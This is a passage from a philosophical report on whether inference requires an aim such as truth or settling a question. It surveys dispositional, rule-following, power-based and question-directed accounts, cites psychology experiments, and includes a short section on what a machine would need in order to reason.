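The main evidence that Ann follows the General Rule is what she would do if things were different. Suppose she opens the fridge and sees a beer. Her two beliefs still lead by modus ponens to the conclusion that there are none left, but she will not draw it. She will decide that Jane had something else, or that there was more beer than she thought. If Joe was the one who told her about Jane, finding out that he is a liar would have a similar effect. Philosophers call this defeat, because the new information defeats a reason that would otherwise have been good enough. People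 also give up whole rules once they see that the rules are fallacious.

McHugh and Way explain this behaviour by higher-order dispositions, which determine when a person follows her ordinary rules and when she suspends or abandons them. The rules themselves, such as modus ponens or believing what people say, don't produce the behaviour. McHugh and Way add that people don't have these dispositions by accident. We wouldn't recognise someone as reasoning if she followed her rules even to conclusions she was already certain were false.

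Hlobil gives a precise version of this account. A person aims at a result in doing something if what she does manifests a disposition that a higher-order disposition can change, and if those changes tend to make the lower disposition produce the result. In Ann's case, the result is a true belief, the lower disposition is her tendency to reason by modus ponens, and the higher-order disposition is her readiness to stop reasoning that way when it would mislead her.

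Horst objects that a disposition is not enough for an aim. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and reliably does, but it doesn't aim to dissolve. This is right, but it refutes only the simplest dispositional account, because sugar has no higher-order disposition that improves the way it dissolves.

Horst expects this reply. He discusses Broome's suggestion that a reasoner must also be prepared to check and correct her tendencies. Checking is different from changing one's behaviour on a brute impulse, and he doubts anyone can explain the difference without assuming the person is already guided by the truth. That would be a good objection if the account relied on checking, but Hlobil's version mentions only dispositions and what they tend to produce, so it doesn't seem circular.

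This version is too easy to satisfy. A thigh bone is disposed to bear weight without breaking. It is also disposed to thicken under heavy loads, which makes it better at bearing weight. So by this definition the bone aims to bear weight. Bearing weight is a function of the bone, but the bone isn't aiming at anything. McHugh and Way could answer that they are only discussing the conscious thought of persons. But then consciousness, or being a person, must be part of what separates having an aim from having a function, and they don't explain how.

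They might do better to point to the range of things Ann responds to. A bone responds to load and a few other things, whereas almost anything could change Ann's mind about the beer, including a look in the fridge, a rumour about Joe or a logic lesson. If range is what matters, having an aim comes in degrees, and there may be no sharp point at which a self-correcting process starts to have one. That seems about right for infants and animals.

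### Following a rule

Horst objects that explaining Ann's aim at truth by saying she follows a truth-preserving rule only moves the problem, because we then have to explain what following a rule is. He doesn't deny that reasoning involves rules, or that anyone who follows a rule has an aim. But if following a rule is acting on an intention, the regress returns. If it is being disposed to conform to the rule, sugar is again a problem, since it would count as following the rule "dissolve when in water".

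Boghossian has two further objections to the dispositional account of rules. First, modus ponens applies to infinitely many cases, including sentences far too long for anyone to take in, but a person's dispositions are finite. Second, Ann is disposed to draw this conclusion about beer, and a similar one about rain, because she follows modus ponens. Following the rule therefore can't be the same thing as having the disposition, since a disposition can't explain itself. His own view, that nobody can analyse rule-following further, avoids the regress but doesn't explain what makes Ann's step aimed at truth.

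Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead propose that rules built into the architecture of the mind guide some inferences. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) stresses that such a rule is more than a disposition, and that it can be a bad rule. For example, inferring p from q and "if p then q" is a bad rule, but it is still a rule because it works the same way whatever p and q are about.

Bad rules are a problem for the idea that an inference aims at truth because it follows a truth-preserving rule. The man who blames Jane because there are none left follows a rule that does not preserve truth, so this idea implies that he isn't aiming at truth, when in fact he is aiming at it badly. Someone could also follow a truth-preserving rule without aiming at truth. She could follow modus ponens for a bet, just as she could follow the rule about trumpets for fun, and even a perfect account of rules would show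 only that she was aiming to conform to it. Valaris rejects the whole approach in *What Reasoning Might Be*, arguing that reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own view of her evidence and that following rules seems ill suited to this.

### A power that explains its own exercise

Horst starts his own account by asking what it takes to aim at anything. Suppose a woman flies to Nepal to climb Everest. Her aim sets a standard for the journey, which goes well or badly depending on whether it gets her closer to the summit. Her aim also explains why she goes. If she were flying out for her cousin's wedding, she would get just as close to Everest, but climbing it would not be her aim in flying. In general, someone aims at a result in doing something if that result sets the standard for what she does and explains why she does it. An intention usually meets both conditions, and Horst argues that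 a certain kind of power can too.

In his view, every power sets a standard. Some flowers turn to follow the sun, and they do it worse in a strong wind than when nothing interferes. The flower then isn't exercising its power fully, though nothing is wrong with it. The power Ann uses in reasoning sets a standard in the same way. Its full exercise is to reach or keep a true belief, and a false belief about the beer falls short of that.

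Sugar's solubility also sets a standard, so it meets the first condition. Horst says it fails the second because it can't fully explain why the sugar dissolves. Somebody also had to put the sugar in the water. Uranium's disposition to decay fails the second condition too, even though uranium decays without anyone doing anything to it. Its decay is random, so nothing fully explains why an atom decays when it does.

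Ann's inference might be set off by considering her two beliefs, wondering whether any beer is left, or just having the beliefs. Horst argues that each of these is already an exercise of the power she uses in reasoning. His main argument concerns belief. He quotes the philosopher Barry Stroud, who says that believing something involves understanding it, which seems to involve at least being able to see some of its connections with other things. If someone said that tomatoes are red but could not infer that they are coloured, we would doubt that she believed what she said. So anyone who can believe something can also reason from it and to it.

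Horst thinks the best explanation is that believing and reasoning are exercises of a single power. They are related like mixing mortar and measuring a wall, which both belong to the ability to build a house, rather than like swimming and cycling, which are separate abilities. When Ann's beliefs about Jane lead her to conclude that there are none left, her power of reasoning is therefore responding to its own earlier exercise. Horst calls such a power self-actualizing. It sets truth as the standard and fully explains the inference, so the inference aims at truth. Ann doesn't need an intention, so the account avoids a regress.

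Horst uses Aristotle's remark that people learn to play the harp by playing it to explain how such a power can get started, even though using it requires having already used it. A beginner's ability develops together with the playing, not before it. This differs from solubility, which a sugar lump has even if it never touches water.

Still, Horst asks more of a power than of an intention. The climber's intention only partly explains her flight. She may have got the idea from a film, and she would have flown somewhere else if she had thought Everest was in Peru. If an intention can explain an action with outside help, it is not clear why a disposition that needs outside help can't give an act an aim. Sugar has no aim, but the reason may not be that it needs water to dissolve.

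Dispositions alone could also explain why believers can reason. McHugh and Way hold that having a belief partly consists in being disposed to reason from it. If they are right, Ann's beliefs are not independent of her disposition to reason in the way that water is independent of sugar's solubility, and the dispositional account already has much of what Horst thought it lacked.

Wright explains the connection without appealing to an aim. He starts from the principle that, unless there is an overriding reason not to, one should do what one believes will satisfy one's desires. The woman who goes to the kitchen for a beer conforms to this principle, but she isn't following it or trying to comply with it. If she regularly failed to act on her beliefs and desires, we would have no basis for saying that she had them. Wright suggests that the basic rules of inference are similar. Ann's thoughts mostly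 have to conform to them for her to have beliefs at all, but she doesn't aim to conform. He admits that common mistakes are hard to explain this way. Some people would infer that there is beer left from the fact that Jane didn't have one, and reasoning like that can't be a condition of having beliefs.

Horst and Wright start from roughly the same fact, that a person can't have beliefs without being able to reason. That fact doesn't settle whether each inference has an aim. If Horst is right, even the man on the bus was aiming at the truth when he got from 400 and 9 to the factors of 391, because he inferred one belief from others. But if every inference has this aim, it can't explain why the pupil goes back to her sum after an interruption while he doesn't. To explain that, we still need to say that she was trying to find something out and he wasn't.

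### Beliefs that come from perception

Ann may believe that Jane had a beer because she saw Jane drink it. That belief seems to aim at truth as much as the conclusion Ann draws from it. But Jane's drinking caused the belief, and seems to have done so in the way that water makes sugar dissolve.

In a note to the clarifications at the end of his paper, Horst says that perception is a problem for him only if it can give someone a reason for a belief without involving the conceptual power that she uses in believing and reasoning. Many philosophers deny that it can. Donald Davidson holds that only something a person believes can be a reason for another belief, so perception without concepts would not be a reason. Horst sides with John McDowell, who argues that perception can give us reasons only because it already involves concepts. If McDowell is right, Ann was exercising the relevant power when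 she saw Jane drinking.

Neither view removes the difficulty, which concerns what triggers the power of reasoning rather than what counts as a reason. Even if seeing Jane drink takes concepts, Ann saw it only because Jane was drinking, and Ann's power of reasoning played no part in Jane's drinking. On Davidson's view, perception is still an outside cause of the belief. Horst distinguishes triggers from background conditions, which only have to be in place for a power to work. Jane's drinking is more like a trigger, because it explains why Ann formed this belief at this moment, just as putting sugar in water explains why the sugar dissolves when it does.

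Once a log is alight, the heat from each burning part sets fire to the next, so its flammability keeps supplying its own trigger, but somebody still had to light it. Horst could answer that the log was flammable before it ever burned, whereas nobody has the power of reasoning before using it. This difference in how the two powers came about does not show that Ann's power set itself off when she saw Jane.

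He could keep what he says about Ann's inference by limiting his account to steps from one belief to another, but he would then need a different account of how a belief based on perception aims at truth. McHugh and Way can use the same account for both. If someone consciously moves from seeing a thing as red to believing that it is red, they would call this reasoning as long as she is aiming at truth. One sign of that aim is that she wouldn't make the move if she thought a red light was shining on the thing. Many perceptual beliefs involve no such conscious step, and McHugh and Way don't count those as reasoning.

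### What a machine would need

Boghossian quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a robot cannot reason if it can't ask itself whether one proposition is consistent with another. The accounts of aiming set different requirements. This report applies them to machines below, which goes beyond what their authors claim.

On the intentional account, a machine would need an intention to believe what is true before it began to reason. Storing the sentence "believe only what is true" would not be enough, because the sentence would have to guide what the machine did. The machine also couldn't infer how to apply the sentence each time, because that would lead to the same regress that threatens Ann. Processors carry out instructions without inferring what they mean, but a processor can also add two numbers without intending anything. Carrying out the stored instruction would therefore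 not by itself show that the machine had the intention.

The dispositional account requires sensitivity to what preserves truth, and an engineer could test for much of this. She could give a machine two premises, then strong evidence against what follows from them, and see whether it gives up a premise. She could also tell it that one of its sources lies. The device that multiplies by two methods would do poorly on such tests because it rejects some results but never changes its methods. If it recorded which method made mistakes and stopped using that one, it would come closer to Hlobil's definition. The engineer would also have to check that the machine was responding to truth and not to something that usually goes with it, such as its users' approval. She could tell the two apart only by looking at cases in which users approve of a false answer.

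Horst thinks a machine that passed these tests would also need beliefs, and that the same power would have to produce both its beliefs and its inferences. A program that derives theorems from whatever premises a user types in looks more like sugar, since the user supplies the trigger. He also imagines a neuroscientist who implants in someone a disposition to move from certain beliefs to others. The person might disapprove of the resulting beliefs, so forming them would not reflect what she thinks the evidence supports. On Horst's account, people acquire the power of reasoning by learning, and they acquire their first beliefs along with it. A machine that learned to believe and to infer in a single course of training would therefore not fail his test just because its makers had arranged the training.

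## Can an inference be drawn without an aim?

A woman is so absorbed in Descartes's *Meditations* that she doesn't notice the door of her flat opening and closing. A moment later she looks up and finds that she believes her roommate is home. The roommate is usually at her partner's, and the person who most often opens the door is the landlord, who the woman knows is abroad. She seems to have used this knowledge to infer who came in, since a habit of connecting the door with her roommate can't fully explain the belief. Yet she wasn't wondering who it was and wasn't aware of having heard anyone.

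In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this example to argue that an inference can be fast, automatic and unconscious. Horst would presumably say that the inference aims at truth because of the power that produced it, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain such inferences without mentioning an aim.

### Steps the mind is built to take

They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition and set three conditions for it. First, the thoughts it connects must have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. There is a right way to divide the sentence "Bananas are often yellow" into meaningful parts, whereas a picture of a banana can be cut up anywhere and each piece will still show part of the scene. Second, a rule built into the architecture of the mind must lead from one thought to the other because of how their parts are arranged. One such rule might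 lead from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and the same rule would lead from "Bertha is a green tractor" to "Bertha is a tractor". Third, nothing else, such as a blow to the head, may be responsible for the step.

Associations, like inferences, take a person from one thought to another, but only inferences respond to evidence. A psychology experiment might lead someone to associate the thought that Donald Trump is president with the thought that the sun will one day explode. Convincing her that the two are unrelated won't break the association, which fades only if she keeps encountering one without the other. But she would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana if she learned that bananas are really red and that she had been the victim of an elaborate prank.

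What can interfere with a built-in rule bears on whether inference needs an aim. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will normally go to the kitchen, but not if she thinks this will wake her baby. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that no belief or desire can stop a built-in inference in this way. Only something below the level of beliefs and desires can, such as a memory limit or brain damage. If a person's desires can't stop the inference, it is hard to see how they could produce it.

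McHugh and Way would look for the aim in how people correct themselves, not in what they want. Ann, for instance, won't conclude that the beer has run out while she is looking at a bottle in the fridge. Built-in rules explain part of this, because seeing the beer gives her new premises that lead to the opposite conclusion. But then she has to give something up, and modus ponens doesn't determine what. Harman (2011) points out in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that the logical rule only concerns what implies what. Someone who believes the premises and already rejects the conclusion may do best to drop a premise. So bare transitions can leave Ann with conflicting thoughts, but something more has to settle what she believes, and an aim could help settle it.

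The man on the bus fits the account well. Once he has thought of 391 as a difference of two squares and remembered how to factor one, a built-in rule and a little arithmetic lead him to 23 times 17. The newspaper reader fits less easily, because the conclusion that the man on the Edinburgh train is innocent is only plausible. To cover such conclusions, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on models in which thoughts have probabilities, and they accept that their account depends on some such model succeeding.

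Some inferences also have the thinker's approval. Most people who think that apples are red, and that red things are coloured, are disposed to think "apples are red, therefore they are coloured". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call an inference that a person is disposed to endorse in this way a rich inferential transition. A logician with a radical theory on which modus ponens is invalid could still move from the same two thoughts to the thought that apples are coloured, but she would reject the step if asked about it.

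Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer rich transitions as a way of meeting the Taking Condition in full. But a person can endorse a step without taking it in order to find something out, so even a rich transition needs no aim. Boghossian argued that a person can't reason with an aim unless she takes her premises to support her conclusion. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, she can also take her premises to support a conclusion she was never looking for.

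### Deductions nobody asked for

If built-in rules produce inferences, people should sometimes draw inferences that their task doesn't call for. Reverberi and colleagues tested this in *Deduction Without Awareness* (2012). As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the experiment, participants saw a premise of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, long enough to read it. Then p flashed for 50 milliseconds, with masks before and after it to keep it out of awareness. This made participants quicker to respond to q. But when q flashed after the same premise, they were no quicker to respond to p, which would be a fallacious conclusion.

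The participants' task was to judge whether a number that appeared afterwards was odd or even. They could do this without drawing any conclusion from the premises, so the task gave them an aim, but not the aim of finding out what the premises implied.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that association can't explain the result, because both p and q had already appeared in the first premise and associations ideally work equally well in both directions. This argument is fair but not decisive, because the participants always read p before q, and people who learn things in a fixed order, such as the alphabet, often find it easier to go through them forwards than backwards. Participants could also respond faster to q without believing it. At most, the experiment shows that a conclusion can become easier to bring to mind even when no one is looking for it.

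*Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (Handley et al., 2011) provides stronger evidence that people can draw an inference without aiming to. Participants read arguments of the modus ponens form and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Sometimes validity and believability conflicted, as when a valid argument led to the conclusion that a feather is heavy. People judging believability then became slower and less accurate, while people judging validity were hardly affected. The deduction only hindered those judging believability, yet they seem to have made it anyway. However, an argument laid out as premises and a conclusion invites the reader to ask whether it is valid, so some of them may have been trying to judge validity too.

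Ordinary reading is less artificial. Lea's *On-line Evidence for Elaborative Logical Inferences in Text* (1995) concerns elaborative inferences, which a reader could skip and still follow the text. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite it as further evidence that people automatically combine separate statements when these fit the mind's logical rules. A reader's aim of following the story may well explain the inferences needed to follow it, but it explains elaborative inferences much less well.

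Another of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples comes from research on effort justification, which Aronson and Mills began in 1959. A student called Marcus goes through a harsh initiation to join a fraternity, and afterwards he likes it more than he would have if joining had been easy. If association explained his attitude, he should like it less, since he now connects the fraternity with pain. They suggest that he unconsciously infers that the fraternity must be excellent, from the premises that he would have been stupid to suffer for anything less and that he isn't stupid. They add that the effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as it should if the inference depends on the second premise.

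But Marcus also has a motive, since he wants to keep thinking well of himself. People with a low opinion of themselves have less to protect, so a motive could explain why the effect disappears among them just as well as a missing premise could. If this motive drives his inference, the inference does serve a goal, though not the goal of getting things right.

### Waiting for a thought

Galen Strawson argues in *Mental Ballistics* (2003) that very little of our thinking is action. A person can set her mind to a problem and bring it back when it wanders, but then she has to wait for something to occur to her. She can't choose which thought will occur, because she would already need to have it in mind to choose it. On this view, reaching a conclusion is something that happens to her rather than something she does.

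Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw nearly the same distinction. They hold that deciding what to think about, how much attention to pay and whether to let one's mind wander is intentional, but the step from premises to conclusion isn't. They find it hard to imagine an undistracted person who has p and "if p then q" clearly in mind but decides not to conclude that q. Valaris cites a similar point that Alfred Mele makes about memory. I can actively bring it about that I remember a name, for example by going through the alphabet, but it doesn't follow that the remembering is itself an action.

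Other philosophers still defend the view that deduction is something we do. Peacocke's *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency* (2026) explains deduction partly in terms of mental action and keeps the condition that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Wu, in a post on his book *Movements of the Mind*, treats deducing as a way of attending. Considering the premises means attending to the situations they describe, and drawing the conclusion means narrowing that attention. Wu's account could well be right about a student working through a proof. But a loud noise can narrow a person's attention without her doing anything, so the account doesn't by itself show that people actively narrow their attention whenever they infer something.

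Strawson's argument also has a limit, which his title brings out. An archer can't steer an arrow once it is in the air, but she aimed it. Likewise, a pupil who asks herself what 17 times 23 is, and waits, has an aim even if the answer comes by itself. To find an inference with no aim, we need a case where the thinker hasn't set their mind to anything, such as that of the woman with her Descartes or the man on the bus.

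Harman doubts that people are ever conscious of reasoning itself, as opposed to some of its results. They are aware of what they say in real or imagined discussions, but not of the processes that lead them to say it. He also finds it hard to distinguish internal reasoning from other unconscious computation. When someone sees a red apple and believes that it is red, her brain has done a lot of processing, and it is unclear whether any of it was reasoning. He says only that reasoning "can be" goal directed, and he never uses a goal to distinguish it from other computation.

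Harman describes some experiments in which participants in simulated trials first gave their opinions on general matters, such as how far to trust a certain kind of eyewitness identification and whether posting on a computer bulletin board is more like writing in a newspaper or talking on the telephone. Then they considered a difficult case that depended on these matters. They disagreed about the verdict, but nearly all were very confident, and their general opinions had shifted to support whichever verdict they reached. They were trying to reach a verdict, and probably none of them was also trying to change their mind about bulletin boards. If the change was reasoning, as Harman supposes, then thinking with one aim can produce conclusions that the aim didn't cover.

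### The pizza and the post office

In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel imagines a diner who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza but tonight wants no more after one. Noticing the change, he concludes that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, he is responding to the pepperoni's saltiness and greasy look, to its reminding him of a person he dislikes who loves pepperoni, and to moral arguments against eating meat that have lately moved him. If the greasy look had been a trick of the light and the arguments hadn't moved him, he would have been less sure.

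In another of her examples, someone waiting in a post office is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The thought came from the clerk's tone of voice, her expressions and the way she handles the packages, but the customer couldn't say what prompted it.

Siegel counts both as inferences because each conclusion is only as well founded as what it is based on. An enemy's liking for pepperoni is a poor reason to avoid it, and the moral arguments may be a better reason. She is arguing against Boghossian's claim that a person who reasons is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others, since neither the diner nor the customer can become aware of this by reflecting.

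Valaris would not count the customer's thought as an inference. He compares mistakes in judging a stranger's emotions from subtle facial cues to perceptual illusions. We can call someone hasty or biased for a bad inference, but she is responsible for misreading a face only in a very thin sense. Siegel assumes that the customer doesn't simply perceive kindness, so her case may differ from his. We could test this by telling the customer that the clerk handles everything carefully out of habit. If the customer then reconsidered whether the clerk was kind, the thought would be unlike an illusion, which stays the same however much one learns about it.

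Even if Siegel is right, an unconscious inference can still have an aim. A woman walking in the rain sees that a puddle is too wide to jump and goes round it. Siegel notes that she doesn't have to say any of this to herself, but she clearly has the goal of keeping her feet dry. The man on the bus is conscious of every step but has no goal. The post office case is useful because it lacks both a goal and conscious steps. The customer didn't ask herself what the clerk was like, and she can't reconstruct how she reached her view.

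### System 1.5 and up

Many psychologists distinguish two types of mental processing, often called System 1 and System 2. *Human Reasoning*, a short book on the psychology of reasoning, describes the first as rapid, intuitive and shared with other animals, and the second as slow, reflective and more characteristic of humans. Boghossian has said that he is interested in "System 1.5 and up", meaning reasoning that is conscious and voluntary even if it is quick and easy. The woman with her Descartes would then not be a counterexample to his view, because her inference isn't the kind he is describing.

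Boghossian (2018) sets out the levels in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. At level 2.0, a person considers something she believes, wonders what else it gives her reason to believe, sees that some conclusion follows, and knows the principle that makes it follow. Level 1.75 is the same except that she doesn't know the principle. At level 1.5, someone thinks that it rained last night and immediately concludes that the streets are wet, with no sign that he asked himself anything. Level 1.25 is for young children, such as a boy who works out where his friend is hiding but may not be able to think about what supports what. Animals, the visual system and machines come below that.

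Boghossian's account of inference includes children but excludes animals and machines. He thinks the study of knowledge needs a notion of inference with three features: the person makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion, her belief then rests on good or bad reasons, and she is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. He excludes machines because we hold their designers or users responsible instead, and animals because he doubts that they could have done otherwise.

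This leaves him with a difficulty at level 1.5, where he admits there seems to be no explicit aim. He thinks that without any aim, nothing would distinguish the inference from an association, and the person couldn't be responsible for it. So he concludes that she has a tacit aim. He compares her to someone who explicitly learned the steps for unlocking her phone and now follows them while thinking about other things. The rules still guide the phone's owner, who tries to recall them when something goes wrong.

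The comparison works best for people who once did explicitly what they now do tacitly. That may be true of the pupil's multiplication, but it is hard to believe that the boy playing hide-and-seek once drew his inferences by asking himself what his beliefs supported. Boghossian replies that children understand the word "so" very early, and that adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. If he is right, children have some idea that one thing can support another, but this doesn't show that each of their inferences has an aim.

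Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish inference from association without appealing to an aim. They check whether evidence changes the transition between thoughts and whether the transition depends on the thoughts' structure. Boghossian's argument against explanations without aims is directed at two other accounts. In one, by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, an inference is a transition between mental states that depends on their content. Boghossian answers that this would include the depressive who thinks of the world's suffering whenever he is having fun. The depressive isn't a counterexample to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, because no general rule leads from a thought about fun to one about suffering.

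Mark Richard imagines that his light won't go on and it strikes him that he probably pulled out a wire while changing the bulb. He thinks an automatic process gave him this conclusion, and that he is responsible for the conclusion because he can decide whether to keep it. Boghossian replies that Richard presumably wondered why the light wouldn't go on, and so had an aim from the start. That seems right, but it doesn't carry over to the newspaper reader, who may have been wondering nothing in particular when he realised that the suspect was on a train.

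### Infants, a crow and a stipulation

Boghossian says he is "stipulating" which kind of inference interests him. Levy, in *Who is a Reasoner?*, objects that philosophers who want to know what reasoning is can't decide by stipulation what counts as reasoning. He thinks reasoning is a natural psychological kind, which exists whether or not anyone has named it, so a definition can be wrong about what belongs to it. He gives two experimental examples that a definition limited to conscious, explicit thought would exclude.

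In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a light panel with her head. Some infants saw her do this with her hands occupied, and others with her hands free. Given a turn, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen free hands used their own heads, against 21 per cent of the others. Levy finds it natural to say that the infants reasoned roughly as follows: the adult turned on the light with her head, and she would have used her hand if she could, so one must have to use one's head. Infants of that age probably lack some of these concepts and aren't conscious of every step.

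The other example is Betty, a New Caledonian crow that Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik studied in the same year. Betty had already used a hooked wire to lift a small basket of food out of a vertical tube. This time she had only a straight wire. She tried it and failed, then bent it into a hook using a crack in a nearby plastic tray and came back for the food. Levy accepts that some people will attribute this to conditioning. He argues only that research on animal minds, not a definition of reasoning, should decide the matter.

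These are good examples against restricting reasoning to conscious thought, but they do little to show that reasoning can occur without an aim. Betty was trying to get food, and the infants were presumably trying to turn on the light, so if they reasoned, they did so in pursuit of a goal in the world. Someone who dropped the restriction to conscious thought could still cite Betty to support the view that every reasoner has a goal.

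Levy also questions whether conscious reasoning is active. Philosophers often argue that it is because reasoning is something we do, but we also do things that aren't active, such as waiting and resting. People also doodle or shift in their chairs without being fully aware of it, so even if reasoning is active, it need not be conscious.

The dispute is partly about the word "reasoning". Boghossian accepts that what people call inference in animals and machines may be nothing more than transitions sensitive to content, and Levy could accept that conscious reasoning has features that an infant's reasoning lacks. Levy argues that a single broad account explains more than two narrow ones, but he recognises that a narrower kind can fall within a broader one, as mammals do among animals. Both definitions might therefore pick out something real. Laukaityte and Colombo propose a continuum from merely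 causal transitions to conscious, verbal inference. If they are right, there may be no natural boundary to argue over.

The disagreement about the wet streets is substantive, because the inference is conscious and everyone counts it as an inference. Boghossian thinks that a tacit aim guides it and that the thinker could have done otherwise if that had seemed desirable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that once the thinker has both premises in mind, nothing he wants can stop the conclusion from occurring to him. Handley's results favour the built-in rule, since participants apparently worked out what followed even though their instructions gave them no reason to. But Boghossian may be right about what happens next. The thought that the streets are wet may occur to someone involuntarily, while he can still choose to look out of the window before believing it.

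### The step and the activity

Valaris, in *Reasoning and Deducing*, distinguishes "deducing", a mental process that operates on contents, from "reasoning" or "inference", which consists in changing some attitudes in the light of others. Most philosophers describe reasoning as both, but he argues that no single thing fits both descriptions. For example, someone who knows that the landlord isn't home can work out what would follow if he were. She gets from premises to a conclusion but forms no new belief about where he is.

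His other paper suggests that an aim might come in when we choose what to consider. Suppose Alma is playing poker and holds the ace of hearts. She has never considered whether Beth might have all four aces. As soon as she does, she sees that it is impossible. Valaris thinks that seeing this just is drawing the conclusion, and that no separate state guides her to it. Her intentions matter only because she can choose which question to consider. If she believed something because she had decided to, that would be wishful thinking. He compares considering possibilities to a chess player going through her opponent's replies to a move, which she can do more or less thoroughly.

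This allows both sides to be partly right, though Valaris himself keeps the Taking Condition and would reject bare transitions as an account of reasoning. A single step needs no aim, but an activity made up of many steps often has one, and it explains things that the steps don't. When the pupil multiplies 17 by 23, each small product may come to her automatically, as 3 times 7 does to most adults. Her aim explains why she works out these products rather than others and then adds them up. Harman notes that any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences and that filling one's mind with them would waste time. Something has to determine which of them a person works out, and a question she wants to answer can do this.

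McHugh and Way would probably think this isn't enough, because they hold that an aim regulates even a conscious inference that takes a moment. If the aim belongs only to the longer activity, it can't determine whether a single inference is good or bad. That must depend on something else, such as whether the rule behind the inference leads from truth to truth.

It is also unclear how to classify a series of steps that no question connects, like the one on the bus. Each step could have occurred without an aim, and the train of thought as a whole had no aim that anyone could name. A question would have given the man a reason to begin, but it would not have made his conclusion any better supported.

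## Is the aim of reasoning truth, an answer, or something else?

A pupil who has to work out 17 times 23 before she can go out to play may only want something to write down, while her neighbour wants the right answer. Both have a question and will stop when they have an answer to it. If reasoning needs an aim, it matters whether aiming at an answer is enough or the aim must be truth, because more systems can have the less demanding aim. The engineer's device that multiplies by two methods starts again until its results agree, which is at least something like trying to settle a question, but it would need to have beliefs to aim at a true one.

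Settling a question is a weaker aim than truth because a false answer can settle a question too. But it requires having a question, which aiming at truth does not. A reasoner can follow McHugh and Way's General Rule, which is to get true beliefs and not false ones, with no question in mind. So the man on the bus, who asked himself nothing, could have been aiming at truth without aiming at an answer.

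### Reasons bear on questions

In *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, Hieronymi (2013) defines reasoning as thought "directed at some question or conclusion". On her view, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone uses in answering one. A detective who concludes that the butler did it thereby believes that he did it, and someone who decides to go to the shop thereby intends to go. Belief and intention are both ways of settling a question, so theoretical and practical reasoning have the same kind of aim.

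This account explains why people can't believe something just because the belief would be useful. Someone lying awake might sleep if she believed that everything would work out. Hieronymi (2019), in *Reasoning First*, points out that this benefit bears on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether everything will work out. A horoscope is a bad reason to expect good fortune, but a person can believe for that reason if she takes the horoscope to bear on what will happen. A chess player, by contrast, can make a poor move on purpose so that the game will end and everyone can go home. Intentions are more like beliefs than like chess moves. A man who would like to please his partner by intending to marry her can't form the intention unless he decides to marry her.

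Hieronymi says that thought must be directed at a question, but how much this requires is less clear. She says that reasoning need not be explicit deliberation, and that taking a consideration to bear on a question means using it to address that question. She also treats believing something as a way of settling whether it is true. By that standard, the man on the bus settled whether 391 is 23 times 17 when he came to believe it, although he had never asked. But any conclusion answers some question, so this standard would give nearly every inference a question without explaining why anyone drew the inference. If the question must already be guiding the thinker, it can explain more, but then the man on the bus didn't have one.

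McHugh and Way object, in a footnote that cites Hieronymi, that a person can answer a question without aiming to get things right. The pupil who wants to go out to play could write down 400 and leave. Hieronymi could reply that the pupil has answered her teacher but hasn't settled the question for herself, because she doesn't believe that the product is 400. This is a good reply, but it brings the two aims much closer together, because Hieronymi says that people can only believe what they take to be true. Someone who settles a question in her sense therefore can't be indifferent to whether the answer is right.

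### Who counts as settling a question?

In *Who is a Reasoner?*, Levy approaches the aim of reasoning by asking when an observer can properly describe someone as a reasoner. He proposes that a person reasons if we can represent her as though she were going consciously and explicitly from premises to a conclusion, even if she isn't. He compares this to the way children describe the tractors in a village where the tractors have a stronger reverse gear than forward gear. The children say that the tractors are afraid of steep hills and climb them backwards to avoid seeing what is ahead. This description predicts quite well how the tractors will climb, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how an engine works.

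Levy thinks reasoning requires a real transition in the person's mind, in which she forms the conclusion-attitude in response to her premise-attitudes. It isn't a useful fiction like the tractors' fear. He suggests, more tentatively, that responding in the right way means aiming to settle a question. On this view, someone planning a journey across London from King's Cross to Bethnal Green isn't reasoning about how to get there if she doesn't mind that her plan only takes her as far as Liverpool Street. She doesn't have to ask herself the question. Her aim can show in whether she notices that she has too little evidence, or that the question isn't worth pursuing now.

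Levy argues that this aim excludes cases that a truth aim lets in, such as "Today is Wednesday, so 71 is prime", which can't go wrong for the same reason as the rule that always leads to 391. He says it is hard to see what question the thinker could be trying to settle. But "Is 71 prime?" seems an obvious candidate, although the day of the week has nothing to do with whether 71 is prime. Levy also requires that an observer, using some minimal standard of rationality, be able to see the answer as one that could settle the question for the thinker. That standard seems to be what excludes the case, and McHugh and Way could adopt it too.

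Levy also considers someone who happens to notice that the parent-teacher meeting will fall on her birthday, since it is on Wednesday. He thinks she is having something more like a flash of insight than reasoning. He admits that intuitions conflict here, and that some such cases may count as aiming to settle a question because he understands this aim so broadly. "Flash of insight" describes the man on the bus less well, because he took several steps, one of which relied on a rule he had learned at school. Levy could say that the man also had this aim, but would then have to explain what it is to aim to settle a question that one has neither asked nor been guided by.

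### An illusion about playing cards

Psychologists have evidence that questions affect how people reason, whatever the aim of reasoning may be. In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* ("erotetic" means having to do with questions), Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) propose that people treat some premises as questions and later premises as answers to them. They think the aim of our untrained capacity for reasoning is to answer questions, not to draw only valid conclusions.

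In *Illusory inferences*, Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015) tested the theory with problems about a large hand of cards. In one problem, participants read that there is an ace and a queen, or else a king and a ten. Then they read that there is a king, and had to say what, if anything, follows. Nearly all said there is a ten.

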